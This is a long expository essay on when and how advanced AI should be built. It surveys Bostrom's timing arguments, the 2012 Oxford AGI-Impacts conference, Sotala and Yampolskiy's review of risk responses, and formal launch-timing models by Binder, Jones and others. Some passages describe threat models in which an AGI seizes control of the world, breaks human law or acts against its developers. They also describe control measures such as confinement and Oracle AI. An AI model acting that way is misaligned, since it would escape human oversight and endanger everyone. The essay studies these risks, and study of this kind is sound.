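# The Ethics and Scheduling of Advanced AI Development

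## What are the questions about scheduling advanced AI, and who first asked them?

The ethics and scheduling of advanced AI development covers how soon people should build machines that match or exceed human intelligence, whether they should work on making such machines safe before making them capable, and what the builders owe to everyone else. Philosophers, computer scientists and a few economists largely developed these questions into their present form between about 2002 and 2015, in papers, surveys and one conference at Oxford. At the time, nobody knew how to build such a machine, and mainstream academics did not regard it as a serious threat.

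Deciding when to build advanced AI is difficult for people who think it could bring either benefits or harm. A machine that did science better than any human might cure diseases and slow ageing, in which case more people would die if it arrived a year later. The same machine might kill everyone if its makers had specified its goals badly and could no longer correct them, and researchers could use an extra year to make that less likely. How long to wait depends on probabilities that nobody has measured and on moral questions on which people disagree.

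### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including domains new to it. This definition follows Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers. Systems confined to one kind of task, such as chess programs, are "narrow" AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguished sharply between narrow AI and AGI for simplicity, but did not assume that the real boundary is sharp. This matters for scheduling because a date for AGI presupposes that it arrives at a particular moment.

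Superintelligence is a stronger notion, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), used the word for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, from scientific creativity to social skills. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either. It can do what no single scientist can, but it is too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom thought that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. If so, deciding to build AGI is almost the same as deciding to build superintelligence.

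An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. This definition includes disasters that leave survivors. In 2003, Bostrom gave the example of a "false utopia" that looks desirable to people now but in which humanity has irreversibly lost things essential to its flourishing. Sotala and Yampolskiy used the term more narrowly, only for threats of extinction, and used "catastrophic risk" for anything that might do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

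Scheduling also involves a moral choice about whose interests to serve. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, the interests of people whose existence depends on our choice count as well. Suppose a fifty-year delay would slightly lower the chance of extinction. Many people now alive would die during the wait and miss whatever a superintelligence might have done for their health. Someone with a person-affecting view weighs that loss against the reduced danger to the same people. Someone with an impersonal view also counts all the later generations who would never live if humanity died out, and may well find that their interests outweigh everything else.

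Bostrom's early work emphasized the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead took the person-affecting stance, a change that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called very uncharacteristic. In the online version, Bostrom warns that he left the impersonal analysis for later and might never do it, so the paper does not settle which date would be best all things considered.

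### When, in what order, and with what duties

The Victorian writer Samuel Butler urged that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" on machines before they destroyed humanity. Sotala and Yampolskiy count this as possibly the earliest response to the danger. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy suggested, more mildly, that researchers might have to give up some lines of AI work, along with parts of genetics and nanotechnology. Neither was proposing when to develop advanced AI, a question that strictly arises only for people who think it may be worth having at some point.

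Bostrom asked this question in 2003, in a short closing section headed "Should development be delayed or accelerated?" He answered that superintelligence should be built "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help humanity escape other existential risks. He openly assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take the gamble anyway. Readers who think humanity could choose never to build it have no reason to accept his conclusion.

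The words "with great care" point to a separate problem, the order in which the work should be done. The mathematician I. J. Good had already touched on it in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That would leave the machine to solve the control problem. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), wanted people to solve it before such a machine was built. One of their recommendations was "differential intellectual progress", meaning that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety should outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AIs are safe. Bostrom had earlier stated a similar rule for dangerous technologies in general.

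Under this rule about order, the right date for advanced AI depends on how fast safety research goes, so nobody can know it in advance. A government could follow the rule by slowing capability research or by paying for far more safety research, and the second option need not delay anything.

The first question about what developers owe others was how to share the gains. Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of what a superintelligence could provide. He reasoned that if the gains were vast, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life, so making sure everyone got a share mattered more than the exact division. He worried that the creators would build a machine to serve only themselves or whoever had commissioned it.

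This argument covers only the case where development succeeds. It leaves out what developers owe to the people they expose to the risk of failure, most of whom have no say in the project. A fair division of the benefits does nothing for these people if the launch kills everyone. A developer could choose the best date for humanity on average and still wrong those who never agreed to the risk. A company could also ask permission from everyone concerned and then launch on a foolish date. Deciding when to launch therefore doesn't settle what developers owe to others, although both questions depend on the same facts about risk.

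### The Oxford conference of 2012

Scholars discussed the three matters together in December 2012, at an Oxford conference called "Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", or AGI-Impacts. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at the university, organised it at St Anne's College on the 10th and 11th, alongside the fifth annual meeting of researchers who were trying to build AGI. Most of the roughly 150 people at that meeting also attended AGI-Impacts, so would-be builders were present when the risks were discussed. In Oxford University's advance notice, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that safety, ethics and social impact "cannot be sprinkled on later, as mere afterthoughts". He was talking about both duties and order, since he meant that developers have to attend to safety while the field is still taking shape.

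The organisers raised a scheduling question in their call for papers, inviting work on which directions of research people should explore most and which they should play down or avoid. They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for the resulting journal issue, Vincent Müller (2014) reported that 9 of the 13 contributions (the papers and two keynote talks) were published. He dropped "impacts" from the title because risks had overshadowed other impacts.

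Two of the nine dealt with prediction, and most of the others with how to give a machine good goals or whether that is possible. Judging by his summaries, none was mainly about when to build AGI or which research to leave alone. The keynote by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro came closest to a schedule. He proposed starting with highly constrained systems, proving mathematically that they stay within their limits, and using them to help design more powerful ones, which he called "safe-AI scaffolding".

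Müller defended the effort by arguing that if a 3% chance of a crash is reason enough to get off a plane, a 3% chance of human extinction is reason enough to do research. This seems sound as a case for research, which costs little compared with what is at stake, but it would be a weaker case for delay. A passenger who gets off the plane loses an afternoon, whereas in Bostrom's 2026 view, people who never board die anyway, of age and disease. Bostrom instead compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Much of the later dispute about timing concerns which of these two comparisons fits.

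In his editorial, Müller seriously questioned "whether rigorous work is even possible at this point". Researchers were trying to control superintelligence before they knew what form it would take. Most of them assumed it would be an agent with goals, rather like a person, but it might have no goals at all, and AI at the time ruled out too few of the possibilities. Superintelligence might also be so much more intelligent than the researchers that they could never understand it, however much they learned. Müller feared that the results would look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy", and continued only because he thought cautious progress was better than none.

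This doubt affects the three matters to different degrees. Calculating the best launch date requires a probability of catastrophe, the sort of number Müller thought nobody could supply. A safety-first rule requires less knowledge, though someone still has to decide which research counts as safety. The doubt affects duties least, since we can ask what a developer owes people exposed to a danger without knowing how large the danger is. Part of the objection is also out of date, because researchers in 2026 have general-purpose AI to experiment on, which they lacked in 2012. The objection still applies to superintelligence, since what researchers learn from present systems may not carry over to it.

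### Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey

The fullest survey of the early proposals is by Sotala and Yampolskiy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley where Sotala worked, published it as a technical report in 2013, and a physics journal published it in 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy covered about three hundred works and sorted the responses to catastrophic AGI risk into three classes: actions society could take, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and internal constraints that shape its goals. They distinguished five proposals in the first class.

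| Societal proposal | What it involves | Verdict of Sotala and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Take no action, because AGI is remote, harmless or welcome even if it replaces us | Rejected |
| Integrate with society | Bring AGIs under law, property rights and shared values | Of use only once someone can build safe AGIs |
| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, surveillance, public support for safety work | Generally in favour, best method unclear |
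| Enhance human capabilities | Raise human minds to a level where they can compete | May buy time, probably not sufficient |
| Relinquish technology | Outlaw AGI or restrict computer hardware | Not viable |

The most careful refutation was of inaction. Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that a person who ignores the risk altogether must be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They found no good reason to be confident of any of them. They added that experts disagree widely about when AGI will come and have a poor record of predicting it, so being sure that AGI is far off is as rash as being sure that it is near.

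Integration fails because it depends on AGIs that are already safe. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that AGIs might respect human property, much as the young respect the savings of the retired, if the law made it in their interest. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that in the long run only other AGIs could enforce the law against AGIs that broke it. Those enforcers would already have to be safe. The scheme also needs a "soft takeoff", in which AI power rises slowly enough for people to keep interacting with the machines and correcting them. In a "hard takeoff", an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, and institutions have no time to adapt.

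They were interested in human enhancement mainly as a way to gain time. The form they took most seriously was uploading, which means transferring the information in a human brain to a computer so that the mind runs there. A trustworthy team of uploaded researchers, run much faster than ordinary people, could do years of safety work in a short time, and might not have to trade safety for speed. But uploading might well arrive after AGI, and research on it might even hasten AGI.

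As for what to do, Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted their favourites by period. For the medium term they picked regulation, human enhancement and three technical measures:

- confinement, which cuts an AGI off from the outside world;
- "Oracle AI", a system that does nothing except answer questions;
- "motivational weaknesses", such as goals so easy to satisfy that the machine gains little by seizing power.

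For the long term, Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred value learning, in which the machine works out what humans value and what they would endorse on reflection. Their fallback was an AGI modeled on humans, which would probably be easier to build but less reliable. Their division by period amounts to a rough schedule. External constraints may contain a system of limited intelligence while researchers work out how to make one that can safely act freely, but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not expect such constraints to contain a true superintelligence.

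They also said people often forget that making some AGIs safe is not enough. A careful team that builds a safe AGI does not protect anyone from a careless team's AGI, so a full solution must make nearly all AGIs safe or stop the unsafe ones from doing much harm. This limits what any single developer can achieve by waiting.

Sotala and Yampolskiy agreed overall with those who saw more funding for research into safe AGI as the primary solution. MIRI did this kind of research, so the recommendation was not disinterested, though the arguments can be judged without regard to who made them. Their verdicts rest on reasoning and historical analogy rather than experiments, and they said that they had no final answers. On timing, they did little more than record a disagreement. Some writers thought it was dangerous to develop AGI until philosophers and engineers had found a safe design, and others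 wanted to press ahead immediately, while tools and hardware were still primitive enough to keep progress slow.

### The research agendas that followed

After 2014, organisations began to publish lists of problems for others to work on. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists problems for people applying for the institute's grants. Most are technical, but some are questions about timing that remain open. These include how much warning there will be before general AI arrives, which developments would be signs that it is coming, what would make governments likely to ban or nationalise the work, and what happens when one country restricts a technology while others invest heavily in it. The only entry on duties is a short one on professional ethics, about the role computer scientists should play in the law and ethics of AI.

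Three years later Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compared the agendas of several research groups. They argued that starting safety work before AGI exists is ordinary prudence, like putting up earthquake-proof buildings in cities where earthquakes are unlikely. The surveys of AI researchers they collected gave median dates for human-level or better AI between 2040 and 2061, with individual answers ranging from a few years ahead to never. They also found that only the Future of Life Institute's agenda was broad enough to cover AGI's legal, economic, political and military consequences, and remarked that one could say public policy on AGI did not exist. By 2018 several institutions supported a research programme on technical safety, but hardly any backed work on what developers owe the public.

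As of December 2026 nobody has launched a superintelligence, and the median dates in those surveys are still well in the future. But companies already have to choose how fast to train stronger systems and when to hold one back, and governments have to choose whether to make them wait.

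## Should superintelligence come sooner or later if humanity's survival is what counts?

One way to choose a date for superintelligence is to ask which date gives humanity the best chance of surviving with its potential intact. Individual wealth and lifespan then count for nothing compared with survival. A year's delay is bad only if something destroys humanity during that year, and good only if it leads to a safer launch, when people put a superintelligent system to full use. Bostrom reasoned this way in 2003.

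### One gamble or two

His argument takes up a single paragraph and has four premises:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later.
2. Other technologies threaten humanity's survival too. Bostrom's example is advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism.
3. A superintelligence, once it exists, could reduce or remove those other risks.
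4. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may therefore face only one gamble. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence as well.

Bostrom concluded that humanity would minimise the overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Even if superintelligence is bound to come eventually, people may still be able to choose when. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts that people cannot prevent it for ever, but in July 2026 the group proposed delaying it until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone and want a ban with no end date, but they still seem to favour building one eventually, according to a note in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If someone thinks a ban could last for ever,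 Bostrom could reply that humanity would still face the other dangers under it.

The protection in the third premise depends on what sort of superintelligence arrives. Bostrom expected the first one to be very powerful and quite possibly unrivalled. He thought it would probably soon develop mature nanotechnology, along with weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive even if superintelligence came first, and the advantage of that order is that a friendly and dominant machine would be there to manage it. If several rival systems appeared at about the same time, or if the first one built whatever its owners asked for, humanity might still face the danger from nanotechnology, and face it sooner.

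The weakest point in Bostrom's argument is the unstated assumption that a project can be about as careful on an early date as on a late one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20% risk. With superintelligence first, humanity's chance of survival is 80%. With nanotechnology first it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the early date is better. But if researchers use the extra years to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 10%, the late date gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and is better. If care takes time, "with great care" and "as soon as possible" conflict, and the conclusion does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. One could read it as "as soon as great care allows", which is sensible but leaves the date open.

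### What a delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), another paper from the same year, estimates what humanity loses by developing slowly. A spacefaring civilisation could support people with the energy that stars are now giving off. The paper assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the region could hold 10^23 at a time, and delaying its settlement by a century would forgo that many lives, or more than ten trillion for every second of delay. If people could live as simulated minds on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

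Bostrom concluded that this argument favors safety over speed, though it looks like an overwhelming case for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is a billion years long, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, as does a one-point rise in the risk of extinction, on average. Bostrom therefore judged a one-point reduction in existential risk to be worth more than ten million years of delay. Realistic delays last years or decades, so for a utilitarian who counts every possible life equally, the effect on risk matters far more than the effect on timing.

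The two 2003 papers are consistent, since "as soon as possible" was itself advice for minimising risk. The ten-million-year figure leaves out anything that might happen during the wait, so it doesn't mean that humanity should wait that long. Researchers have put the combined risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, below one in 870,000 a year. If the risk were as high as that limit, natural causes alone would leave humanity about a one in 100,000 chance of lasting ten million years.

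Many people will object to an earlier step in the argument, counting people who may never exist. The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh discussed this in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. On a strict person-affecting view, never being born harms nobody. Leigh found it hard to believe that further lives worth living have no value, and pointed to the ordinary wish to be a good ancestor. Most people share that wish, but it is a much weaker commitment than the one behind Bostrom's arithmetic, which counts a possible person in another galaxy as much as a neighbour.

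A second way to resist Bostrom's conclusion is to discount the future, as economists do when they compare incomes at different dates. Leigh calculated that a discount rate of 5% a year, applied to lives, would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all eight billion people now living. That is a good reason to reject such a high rate for lives, though it doesn't rule out a very low one. Bostrom thought his conclusion would still hold with some discounting and some departure from adding up welfare across people.

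The person-affecting view changes the calculation a great deal. Bostrom first assumed that nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to benefit from space colonization. Under that assumption, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss in the same range as those from poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them could live enormously longer, the risk that they die of old age first becomes a strong reason for speed. Someone who counts future generations does not have this reason to hurry and needs to know only which date makes survival most likely.

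### State risk, step risk and the best date

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied two terms for this problem, "state risk" and "step risk". A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. An asteroid strike is an example, since humanity faces that risk every year until somebody can deflect asteroids. A step risk is one that people run once, in making a transition such as launching a superintelligence. Going slowly does not in itself make a step safer, but people can use the time to prepare.

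*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model that trades the two off. Let h be the background hazard, the yearly probability of extinction while no superintelligence exists, and let P(T) be the launch risk, the probability that a launch after T years ends in catastrophe. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, so its chance of coming through is

exp(−hT) × (1 − P(T))

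Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by the proportion h. It raises the second factor, because launch risk falls. If safety work reduces launch risk at a proportional rate k, then P falls by kP in a year, and the chance of a good launch, 1 − P, grows by the proportion kP/(1 − P). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain is larger than the loss:

kP/(1 − P) > h

The best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal. Solving for P gives

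P = h/(h + k)

If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (a continuous rate k of 0.105), humanity should launch when the risk reaches 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9%. That takes about 38 years and gives an overall survival chance of 95.4%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

Launching after 30 years gives humanity a 95.0% chance of survival, and launching after 50 years gives 94.9%, so missing the best date by a decade lowers that chance by about half a percentage point. Larger errors matter more, and launching much too early is far worse than launching much too late. A launch after ten years gives only an 82% chance, while waiting a century still gives 90%.

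The answer depends heavily on the background hazard. In the table, launch risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk at the best date | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 102 years | 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95.4% |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years | 77% |
| 5% | 32% | 4 years | 55% |

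If the hazard were above about 10.5% a year, humanity should launch superintelligence at once. A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own hazard of 1% into the formula instead of humanity's 0.1%. It would then launch at nearly ten times the risk that is best for everyone.

The starting risk does not change the acceptable risk, only how long it takes to get there. Someone who thinks a launch today would be 90% likely to end in catastrophe should wait less than six years longer than someone who says 50%, provided they agree about the rate of safety progress. Disagreement about that rate matters more. If launch risk falls by 2% a year instead of 10%, the best wait is 117 years. If the risk halves every year, the best wait is about eight years. If it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves nothing and humanity should launch immediately.

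This last result looks perverse, and it follows from holding the background hazard constant. Any constant hazard eventually leads to extinction, so the model favours launching at some point, however dangerous the machine is. If safety work stalled for good with the launch risk at 30%, the formula would favour launching immediately. But if measures such as better vaccines or fewer nuclear weapons could bring the background hazard down towards zero, humanity might do better never to launch. Assuming a constant hazard excludes that option, as does accepting Bostrom's claim that superintelligence will come anyway.

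### How large are the two numbers?

Nobody has measured h or k. For h, Leigh's lecture quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's subjective estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the coming century, or about 0.18% a year, which gives a wait of 32 years. But Ord's figure includes the danger from AI, so it is too high for a background hazard.

Bostrom seems to have changed his mind about the balance. In 2003, judging by humanity's survival, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. By 2014, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, he thought the state risks of a world without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI. This was a large part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware, which would bring machine intelligence sooner, was probably bad for humanity in the long run.

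The guide also gives an objection by Kenzi Amodei, who argued that the background risks may be much larger than they look. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign that anyone has colonised the space around them. At least one step between a star's formation and a visible spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely hard to get past. Writers call this step the Great Filter. It is no threat to humanity if we have already passed it, but if it lies ahead, we will probably fail there as everyone else has. An AI that seized power and spread through space is unlikely to be the filter, because it would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. A filter ahead of us would then have to be some other danger, probably one that strikes before superintelligence.

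This is ingenious, but I wouldn't be the only reader to hesitate over it.

The hard step may be the origin of life, which we have already passed. One participant in the reading group also replied that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet, so nobody elsewhere would see anything. The argument is a reason to be less sure that h is small, but it does not establish a value for h.

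The value of k is no better known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the economics of a company dividing its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. Gan pointed out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, and had to fit the number to the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the resulting scenario, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. At that pace, the 38-year wait in Binder's model shrinks to about two and a half years. The comparison is loose, because Gan's hazard is a monthly rate for a series of models and not the risk of a single launch, but two defensible guesses at k still put the best date decades apart.

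Gan also treats AI itself as a source of state risk. A capable model in use can act against its developers' intentions in any month, so the risk accumulates for as long as the model runs. Slowing down prolongs this exposure, and it does not reduce the risk of each step to a stronger model unless researchers learn something in the meantime. Therefore, h is probably higher if the world waits with powerful AI already deployed than if it waits without it.

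### When prosperity counts as well

The discussion so far leaves out the value of a richer world. In the working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones includes it and asks how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, every year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. Society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the value today is roughly 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, the threshold is 10, so society should use the AI until the value of life rises to 10. With a yearly risk of 2%, the threshold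 is 5, which the value of life already exceeds, so society should stop at once. Jones called the two risk figures "completely made up".

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on diminishing marginal utility, which means that extra consumption adds less to wellbeing the more people already have. Economists describe the strength of this effect with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, a year of life today yields 6 units, and infinite wealth would yield 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

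In Jones's second model, the only decision is whether to adopt the AI at a one-time risk. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
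| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies taking only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because, as Jones put it, they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so a person can weigh years of life gained directly against years lost.

In the model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings no medical gains, but raises it if AI also halves the death rate. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption on offer, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and raises it from 30% to 91% in the second. The acceptable risk rises with medical gains because all later generations would live longer too, and a planner who hardly discounts the future counts them almost in full.

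The 91% figure does not show when to launch the AI, because in Jones's second model a society that declines it never gets it, and every later generation loses the longer lives. If the society could wait thirty years for a safer launch, it would lose only thirty years of those benefits, which is almost nothing by the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*. Jones acknowledged that safety investment might make delay the best choice and that he had left this out. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added safety progress during a pause. After the code was corrected in August 2025, a pause of some length turned out to be best in cases where the original program had failed to find one.

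### Growing out of danger

Diminishing marginal utility also supports an argument for speed, which Leopold Aschenbrenner made in a 2019 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Existential risk may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and fall later, as a wealthy society pays to control them. Risk may be near its peak now, in a "time of perils" when humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth raises the annual risk for a while but gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

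In Aschenbrenner's model, risk grows with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. If the effect of safety spending is stronger, risk fades without any special effort. If the effect of consumption is somewhat stronger, risk rises and then falls, as described. If it is much stronger and new ideas also become hard to find, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) later gave a simpler version of the argument that needs no assumptions about spending. Suppose the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each one, and so halves the risk accumulated there. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does no harm. If it does fall, acceleration helps. Stopping for good is eventually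 fatal because today's hazard would continue for ever. Returning to the technology of 1924, when the hazard may have been lower, would not help either, because humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

The gain from speed is modest in their worked example. With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a 65% chance of long-term survival, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The benefit would disappear if the same leap reduced AI researchers' preparation enough to add just over one percentage point to an otherwise negligible launch risk.

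The launch of a superintelligence is a step risk, so the result for state risk does not apply to it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner examined risks that come from developing new technologies instead of from having them. If each development is equally dangerous alone or alongside others, speed does not change the total risk. If simultaneous developments make one another more dangerous, going faster raises the risk, though a good policy response can offset this. If all the danger comes from new developments, stopping development completely is safest.

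Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assumed that all technologies accelerate together. In their example of what happens otherwise, consumption technology speeds up while safety measures keep to their old schedule, and the chance of survival falls from positive to zero. A company that trains stronger AI faster than anyone learns to control it is closer to this case than to general economic growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a later version of their paper, says in its abstract that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. One can accept this about the economy as a whole and still want superintelligence to come late.

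### Survival on what terms?

Binder's formula gives every future in which humanity survives the same value. But a dictator might use a superintelligence to rule forever, or the superintelligence might keep people alive in conditions none of them would have chosen. These are existential catastrophes too, so anyone using the formula should count them in P. Counting them makes P harder to estimate, because researchers would have to judge the politics of a launch as well as its engineering. It also makes h larger, because a permanent tyranny could arise without superintelligence. Aschenbrenner explicitly left the slow spread of irreversible global authoritarianism out of his model.

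Some outcomes might be worse than extinction. If a failed launch would on average be as bad as a successful one is good, perhaps because some failures involve enormous suffering, each percentage point of launch risk reduces the expected value of launching by twice as much. The acceptable risk in the 38-year example then falls from 0.9% to about 0.5%, and the best wait lengthens by nearly seven years. Uncertainty about safety progress has a larger effect, but this one would grow if the worst outcomes were much worse or more likely than assumed here.

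The opposite worry is that survival gets too much weight. Jones's planner considers the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies equally bad, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones noted that many people feel otherwise, and that this might justify more caution. Their feeling makes sense if the continuation of humanity has value beyond the lives of its present members. Someone who doesn't share that feeling has much less reason to wait 38 years, because most of today's adults would be old or dead by then.

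Animal welfare further complicates the goal of human survival. Leigh's lecture cites O'Brien's (2025) argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than wellbeing, and that the total welfare of animals on Earth may already be negative. If so, humanity's survival would be good for animals mainly if future people chose to reduce that suffering, and a launch date that maximised the chance of survival would do nothing to ensure that they did.

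## How long should people alive today want the launch delayed?

The delay that gives humanity its best chance of survival, 38 years in the worked example above, may be far too long for people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which began to circulate in February 2026, Bostrom calculated what delay would be best for them. He took the person-affecting view and counted only the length and quality of their lives. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he already thought in 2014 that this view favours speed.

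Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for advanced coronary artery disease. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once or give them many more years in better health. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient could die waiting. Yampolskiy and others had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because someone who declines to play Russian roulette loses nothing, whereas people would go on dying at a rate of 170,000 a day if they declined superintelligence.

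### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's first model, people must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

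(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. At a risk of 96%, for example, life expectancy is 4% of 1,400, or 56 years, which is more than 40, even though everyone dies on the day of the launch in 24 cases out of 25.

The break-even risk depends on how much superintelligence extends and improves life. If superintelligence stopped ageing and also made life twice as good as it is now, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If it failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

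The first model compares launching only with never launching, so the 97% figure does not mean that a launch at such a risk would be wise. In Bostrom's next model, people who face a 95% risk and can reduce it by 10% a year should wait more than 15 years. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, took 97% to be the risk that the first model makes acceptable. Bostrom replied in the discussion of his paper that saying so could be "highly misleading", because the model leaves out who gets the benefits and how reluctant people are to gamble with their lives.

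### Waiting for a safer launch

The second model lets people choose the launch date. Let m0 be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, which Bostrom set at 1/40, and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch, which he set at 1/1,400. As before, P is the launch risk and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it.

Suppose people are deciding whether to put off the launch for one more year. They gain a year of ordinary life. The launch also becomes safer by kP, and since a successful launch gives each person 1/m1 further years on average, this adds kP/m1 years to their life expectancy. Against this, each person has a probability m0 of dying during the year and missing a launch worth (1 − P)/m1 years. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

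1 + kP/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1

The two sides are equal when

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

and people should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. Bostrom's appendix gives the same result as a waiting time, where P0 is the launch risk today:

t = (1/k) × ln[P0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)]

If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (k = 0.105), the first year of waiting adds about 75 years to life expectancy and subtracts about 17. The gain shrinks as the launch gets safer, and it equals the loss after 9.4 years, when the risk reaches 18.6%. Launching then gives a life expectancy of about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. In the model, about a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait, and the launch still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing the rest.

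The 38-year delay that is best for humanity's survival would give people alive today a life expectancy of only about 560 years, which is less than they would have with an immediate launch.

The table gives the best wait for other starting risks and rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
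| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
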